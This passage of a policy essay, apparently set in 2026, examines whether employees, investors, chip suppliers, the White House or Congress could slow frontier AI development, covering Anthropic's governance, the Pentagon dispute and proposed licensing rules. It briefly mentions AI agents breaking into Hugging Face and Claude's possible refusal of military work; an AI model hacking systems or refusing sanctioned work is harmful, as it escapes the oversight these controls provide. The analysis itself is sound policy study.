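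The number of signatures grew quickly. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan reported over 1,200 on 29 July (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August.

Many of the signatories were executives. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The signatories want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. His colleague Joshua Achiam doesn't know what form the tools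 should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Google's Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman had already said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore poor evidence on whether staff can make an unwilling employer slow down. The signatories also didn't threaten to leave, and there were too few of them to stop much work. Even if all 1,324 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been a quarter of its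 staff, whereas over nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter there.

Two disputes over military work are better tests of employees' power. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it withdrew that promise in 2025. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen restrictions on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused because it wouldn't allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would need far more pressure to stop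 the training of frontier models, because that is their companies' main business, while Maven was a small part of Google's.

Individual resignations matter mostly for the information they make public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes his warning more credible, but Anthropic released a new model later that month. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, even though refusing put his vested shares at risk. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them, which left them freer to speak but didn't slow any training. The most consequential departures probably sped up the race, because Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic,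 one of its strongest competitors.

Job candidates may have more influence than people who leave. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he doesn't name any examples. His claim is plausible for practices that require little of a company, but less so for a demand to stop training, because the company would have to give up the work it is hiring for.

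Equity can weaken all this pressure. An employee who leaves loses any unvested shares, and one who stays loses money if a pause lowers the share price. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 Anthropic employees, roughly half the staff, each hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Wealth can also make employees more independent, since someone who can sell a fortune in shares doesn't need the job. It isn't yet clear which effect is stronger at Anthropic, because its shares have traded only since November.

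Employees could lose all their leverage if AI takes over their work. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement. A company whose models did most of its research could survive a walkout that would cripple it today, so staff who want to use their leverage have a reason to do so early.

### Investors

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, with Google and Nvidia buying $10 billion each, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic expected to receive about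 $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees. It already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

With that much in the bank, Anthropic could keep going for a long time even if investors refused to give it more. A long halt would be difficult, though, because it has already promised to spend so much. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months from 30 September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, and must pay for some of them "regardless of actual usage".

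At that rate, six weeks of compute costs Anthropic about $8 billion. A six-week delay to pretraining wouldn't waste all of that, because the company could use the chips to serve customers and run other research. But it has ordered enough capacity for fast growth to continue, so a halt long enough to stop that growth would leave it paying for data centres it didn't need.

Investors seem to have tolerated a short delay to pretraining. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay and the possible cost of caution, but they still paid $83 a share, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. Their estimates of the company's value had fallen during the autumn, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) links the falls to a briefing on the company's finances and a drop in technology shares.

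Anthropic's investors also cannot simply vote for faster development. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how it divides financial and voting rights among five classes of shares.

| Class | Held by | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
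| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

While Anthropic's founders agree on how to vote, nobody can outvote them on ordinary matters. If most of them can't agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) therefore went slightly too far in concluding that public shareholders have "zero voice". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. Shareholders who wanted the company to go faster would therefore find it hard to win in court just by showing that caution had cost them money.

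The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They can overrule shareholders in choosing most of the directors, but they have no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By October one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, as loops (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. This left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. According to thezvi, the structure adopted for the flotation lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

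The trust has publicly used its power only to appoint directors. Nobody has reported it removing a director or blocking a model over safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's governance, argues that none of the trust, management, customers, compute partners or public shareholders is in a position to pause development. By its standard, a governed pause must apply to building the next model, begin before release and follow a rule that the company accepted in advance. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capability research arguably meets all three conditions, but management wrote the rule and can repeal it.

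The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has legal control of OpenAI and can appoint and remove the company's directors. It held about a quarter of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions, one of which was that the Foundation's safety committee could halt a model's release. The nonprofit's board had used its power in 2023 to dismiss Altman, but then had to take him back. There is no public sign that the Foundation has overruled management since. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure got in the way of going public.

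OpenAI depends more on investors' goodwill, because it is still raising money privately and doesn't expect to list its shares before 2027. On 29 September, in the middle of OpenAI's 11-day training pause, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion, so the pause didn't stop it from looking for money. In October, OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue at $50 billion and on course for $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers, which cited Reuters' sources. It was also hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. Because OpenAI is raising money on the success of its latest model, it has an obvious reason to release another one.

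### Chip suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that developers use for training, although companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control essential steps in making them. Nvidia earns more when developers build more data centres, whichever developer is ahead. It has a $10 billion stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic has agreed to spend far more, up to $86 billion, renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, a rival developer, in deals worth up to $120.5 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026).

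How governments slow AI down therefore matters a great deal to Nvidia. In September Amodei suggested either limiting the compute that developers use for capability research or blocking models that pass capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. By November he preferred thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observed that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas thresholds wouldn't. But Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic shares doesn't seem to have won it support on China. The shares carry no vote, and 11 days after the flotation Amodei repeated his call to keep export controls on chips.

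Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued against those controls for years. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He argues that the controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that America does better if the world's developers, including China's, build on American technology. The argument has some merit, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia will pay its competitors, which helps them catch up. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in selling to China.

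Huang had to defend Nvidia before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He publicly acknowledged for the first time that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators reminded him that he had told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly broken the export rules and that the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer".

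Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive there. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang said he didn't believe she was a spy and that he hadn't given her sensitive information. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of its chips. The Justice Department is investigating, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

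Huang told the senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. He announced a board committee to oversee export controls and a tool called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's report *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Senators of both parties were unconvinced. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He also raised reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which requires no smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of having lied to the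 public and to investors. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had heard from Huang and Nvidia's general counsel that week. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (KIOS, 2026) reports that Mast said the company probably had the controls of a business that makes chips for video games.

The smuggling weakens the simplest arguments both for and against the export controls. If Chinese buyers go to such trouble to get Nvidia chips, Chinese chips probably aren't good enough yet, so the controls still have some effect. But some chips get through, and the company best placed to notice gave assurances that turned out to be wrong.

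Nvidia's influence in Washington depends partly on Jensen Huang's access to President Trump. Huang told a Senate committee that he had given $25 million towards the White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He had also travelled with the president in China. None of this proves that he changed a decision, and Republican senators still criticised him at the hearing.

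### Which group could stop a developer?

Nvidia could refuse to sell a developer more chips, which would delay the developer's next data centre. It has no way to switch off chips remotely once they are delivered, and in 2025 it argued publicly against building one. Cloud companies could act faster because they run the data centres and could turn off a customer's access. Anthropic spreads its work across Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers, so one supplier could delay that work, but several would have to act together to stop it. Doing so would probably mean breaking contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a joint refusal to supply could violate antitrust law.

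Employees could stop a single company if nearly all of them left, as OpenAI's directors learned when staff threatened to move to a competitor. Such a move wouldn't stop AI development for long, because the employees would take their skills with them. A strike across all the leading developers could stop it for longer, but nobody has organised one, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked the government to act instead.

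Of the three groups, investors have the least power to stop a developer. They could delay OpenAI by withholding new money, but Anthropic has enough cash to continue without them for some time. Investors mostly push developers to go faster, because they are paying for growth. Chip and cloud suppliers also push for speed, since a slowdown would cut their future orders. These suppliers are the companies best able to stop every frontier developer at once, but they would lose a great deal of money by doing so and are unlikely to try unless a government orders them to.

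## Why does the White House favour strategic advantage?

Chip and cloud suppliers are unlikely to act without an order, which the US government could give. President Trump doesn't want to give one, because he believes America leads China in AI and would waste its lead by slowing down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland in September, two days after Amodei's first essay. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called people who want a slowdown a negative force. He also dismissed the companies' warnings as "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard America needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

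### Military, economic and ideological reasons

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has made the military argument most clearly. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in October. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that he thinks falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, while being first would help America deal with them. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) adds that he had already rejected a pause because other countries would keep going. Trump similarly called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in his introduction to America's AI Action Plan (July 2025).

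The economic argument is that AI keeps the American economy growing. Random Lengths News' *Whoever Wins AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, cites estimates that AI accounts for about half of this year's growth in the S&P 500 share index. Trump has asked when industry leaders ever before called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In November he persuaded Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang, whom it had asked to step down over his personal relationships. HuffPost Greece's *CNN*, which summarises an analysis by the American broadcaster, reports that Trump described Huang as too important to the economy and the defence industry to lose.

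The administration also objects to regulation on principle. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still praising the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks suspects the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", rules that protect established firms from newer rivals.

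Trump says regulation would bankrupt the leading developers, while Sacks says it would protect them. They can't both be right, and Sacks has the better argument, since a large company can usually afford compliance more easily than a small one. KUNR described Sacks as backing the idea of a slowdown, but in his posts he supports only a company's decision to slow itself down.

### Objections to the case

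Developing transformative AI first gives a country little advantage if nobody can control it. Clayton's argument covers risks from adversaries, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Trump's answer is that robots won't take over the world, but he hasn't given any evidence for this prediction about alignment.

Some rules would use up more of America's lead over China than others. If all progress stopped during the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposes, one wait would use up a sixth to a half of the 6-to-12-month lead he thinks America has. Several waits in a row could erase the lead, so the administration's worry about this proposal is reasonable. The worry is much less reasonable for outside audits or a duty to report break-ins, which would take little time away from training.

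Another objection is that the argument works against any slowdown. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once the administration treats technological leadership as essential to security, it can call every proposal to slow American developers strategically dangerous. The administration can reply that Beijing has also rejected a slowdown and that Chinese companies have been catching up. This is a good reply to anyone who wants America to stop alone, but it doesn't answer proposals for a joint slowdown, and Trump has since agreed to a dialogue with China on AI. Game theorists have also modelled races that leave even the winner worse off.

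### Export controls

Export controls are the government's main tool for holding China back. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Trump kept the controls but made exceptions. His administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, if the government received 25 per cent.

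The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the military argument. Random Lengths News concludes that Trump uses hostility to China as a tool and drops it whenever it threatens the AI economy. Officials defend the sales with Huang's argument that they keep China dependent on American chips. He may be right, but a government that put its lead first probably wouldn't sell its rival better chips for a share of the price.

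In June 2026 the administration also used export-control law against an American developer, banning Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. The Straits Times reported that the administration had to rely on this law because America has no law specifically on AI safety. So the executive branch can take a finished model off the market without asking Congress. Stopping a training run this way would be harder, but it might be possible because many researchers at American developers are foreign citizens, and export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export.

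### Procurement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy from a company, or stop its contractors from doing so. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company later sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The talks failed in February 2026, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the department made the label official in early March. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it. Defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in military work.

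The government relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under one statute was invalid and unconstitutional. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

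On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets the government exclude a supplier that might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" its systems. Anthropic argued that this required malicious intent. The majority held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks and could in theory push updates, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor openly and honestly enforcing its restrictions.

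The majority's reading is very broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply chain risk. It also notes that the government kept using Anthropic's special version of Claude after the designation, which makes the emergency harder to believe. The court answered that the government's continued work with Anthropic had been limited, and that the need for speed was real because the Iran War began within days of the dispute.

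On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the petition, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing. Two days later, with the designation still in force, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's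 favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute shows that the government can punish a developer more easily than it can make one obey. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The $200 million contract it lost was worth about 0.3 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue, and investors bought its shares in record numbers in November. The designation costs Anthropic more than the lost contract, since every firm that does military work has to check where it uses Claude, but other government agencies and civilian customers can use Claude as before.

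The Pentagon may not need Anthropic to give in, because it has other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use at the end of February, within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and Google reportedly signed a similar deal later. Competition between developers therefore gives the government influence over how the military uses AI, but much less over the pace of training new models, which the Pentagon never asked Anthropic to change.

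### Emergency powers and a national project

During the dispute Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The act lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. The Pentagon eventually excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it. The government could use the act to move a military data centre to the front of the queue for chips or electrical equipment, but it is much less clear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model.

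The president also cannot simply take over a developer. When President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Intelligence agencies can still warn developers about spies, and officials with security clearances can test their models against secret information. This classified cooperation can protect a lead, but only if the company wants to take part.

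In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government project to build human-level AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up can't protect its models from Chinese spies or safely manage superintelligence, so officials would step in as soon as they understood what was coming. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to fund vast data centres. The companies might work with the government as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be literally seized.

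The United States has no such project yet, though Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025. It builds a shared AI platform for scientific research at the Energy Department's laboratories and leaves frontier models to the companies. A full national project would also be extremely expensive. Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure alone total about $900 billion, roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year.

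### The voluntary measures

In three of its measures, the administration asks developers to take more care, which fits less well with a race. The first was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly withdrawn an earlier version after technology executives had already gathered for the signing.

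The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the process, which is partly classified. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would see their results only "as appropriate", with no deadline for a response and little chance to contest a decision that their model needs review. A developer that declines breaks no rule, because the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. But Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came off the market that same month, so a developer that declines knows the government can also get models withdrawn.

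The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, asks more of the companies and less of the government. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment and stop them from hacking other systems
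- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reported. A company that lied about its audits might still face legal action for deceiving consumers or, if it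 is publicly traded, investors, but it would be punished for the lie rather than for the unsafe model.

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its name follows an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, government personnel chief Scott Kupor and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, who had been one of Anthropic's fiercest critics in the contract dispute. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consider how companies report hacks and other incidents. The force promises a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It sets no rules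 for developers.

The only real penalties come from existing criminal and civil law. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. The task force will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Most of this work targets criminals and foreign states that misuse AI, and it would do little about a developer that loses control of its own model.

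### Strategic advantage or private competition?

The administration shares the goal of the state-controlled project that Martin and colleagues describe, but it hasn't organised AI development that way. Several private companies are competing to build the technology with their own investors' money. The government removes rules, restricts China's access to some chips and intervenes when it wants something specific. This is closer to private competition with state support, and it resembles the Light-Touch scenario that Barnett and Scher consider untenable. The label fits imperfectly, though, because a light-touch government wouldn't ban a model, blacklist a developer or persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive.

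Supporters of a national project hope that a leader with a secure advantage could use part of it to make AI safe. Currently, however, no single actor controls the American lead over China. A developer that slows down loses ground first to its American rivals, and the White House has declined to make them all slow down together. America therefore takes on many of the risks of a race without the main safety benefit that strategic advantage is supposed to offer.

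### What might change the president's position?

Trump has already acted when a model looked dangerous enough. The review order and the ban on Anthropic's models followed fears about hacking in the first half of 2026. But the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that followed it produced only a voluntary accord, so he would probably impose compulsory rules only after something worse. The Straits Times expects policymakers to act only after a serious event, such as an AI-enabled attack that disrupts critical infrastructure or a financial institution.

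Losing an election doesn't seem to have changed Trump's support for AI. Democrats won majorities in November and may investigate what AI companies did to win his favour, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) reported that by the end of that month he still said he was "100 percent in favor" of the technology. The conservative backlash it described was mostly about his demand that everyone say "super intelligence", so it isn't good evidence that his supporters want AI to slow down.

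Money may have more effect. Trump's reversals on chip sales suggest he will give up part of the lead for revenue or a deal. He also watches the stock market closely, and HuffPost Greece reports that the jump in Nvidia's shares after Huang's return eased his worries about the market. A crash in AI shares would weaken the economic reason for racing, but it could just as easily make him more protective of the companies.

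The president's advisers are unlikely to push him towards a slowdown, since he still listens to both Sacks and Huang. Clayton's report is due by 1 February 2027. Clayton's task force is already looking at how companies report hacks, so a stricter reporting system is the change he could most easily recommend without giving up the goal of being first.

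## Could Congress and the states impose a different course?

Congress can pass a law that the president opposes, but only if two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. If every member votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they and their independent allies held only 47 Senate seats before the midterm elections, so they will need many Republican votes for an override. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster before they reach the president.

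### What Congress can do without the president

In January 2021 Congress enacted the annual defence bill over Trump's veto, with large majorities from both parties. Members who want AI rules could attach them to a similar bill, because a president can't veto only part of a bill.

Congress also decides how much agencies may spend and on what. It could pay for more government testers, or refuse money for a national project to build transformative AI. But spending bills need the president's signature too, and the Trump administration has withheld money Congress had approved. Frontier developers raise their own funds, so a cut in federal spending wouldn't slow them much.

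Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and can subpoena witnesses and documents. Jensen Huang first publicly acknowledged chip smuggling at a Senate hearing, so questioning can bring out facts that a company would rather not discuss. If a witness defies a subpoena, though, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

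Congress depends on the executive most of all for enforcement. In April 2024 it voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then put off enforcing it for about a year, until a sale went through. He could do the same with an AI law passed over his veto, unless that law let state attorneys general or injured people sue.

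### The federal bills

Congress hasn't yet passed a law on frontier AI, and any bill still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to start again. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act over the summer. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

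Trahan and Obernolte also negotiated a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI, a legal think tank, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities led her to support the draft.

In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. In September, Semafor called it the only viable option before 2027 and said the senators might introduce it within a week. Disagreements with Anthropic later put agreement on the bill on hold, according to Punchbowl sources cited by the market news service Newsquawk. That suggests a developer can delay a bill, but it is unclear whether Anthropic wanted a weaker or stronger one. Thune will also stop being majority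 leader in January.

Other members want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive legislation for the new Congress and some senators want a special committee on AI. Trump would probably veto a bill with only Democratic support, so the bipartisan drafts are a better guide to what could become law while he is president.

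### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has made the most detailed proposal of any frontier developer's chief executive. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside testers found unacceptable risks. His November essay would extend that power to models still in training. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, itemises its five principles for legislation:

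1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
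3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could work for the government or for licensed private bodies.
4. A much more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before helping to improve future frontier models.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that lacked them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

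The risk assessments cover internal models because, Parekh explains, these can go wrong or be stolen as easily as models on sale. He describes the government's powers over testing and thresholds as close to a "license to train". He finds no comparable powers in the proposal OpenAI published the same day, which gives government no role.

thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that the law could stop a reluctant company from writing a meaningless one. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with California law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He has similar doubts about audits, because the leading developers already test their models and a test matters only if failing it has consequences.

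Another objection is that the regulator could abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, Freedom Bunker reported. The government's treatment of Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute makes this a serious worry. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but the president would probably still choose the head of the agency.

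### How the 60 to 90 day wait would work

Suppose a developer trains a model that is much better than its predecessor at AI research. Under the proposed law, the developer couldn't immediately use it to design experiments or write training code for the next frontier model. The older model could continue that work while people studied the new one, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment and security research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

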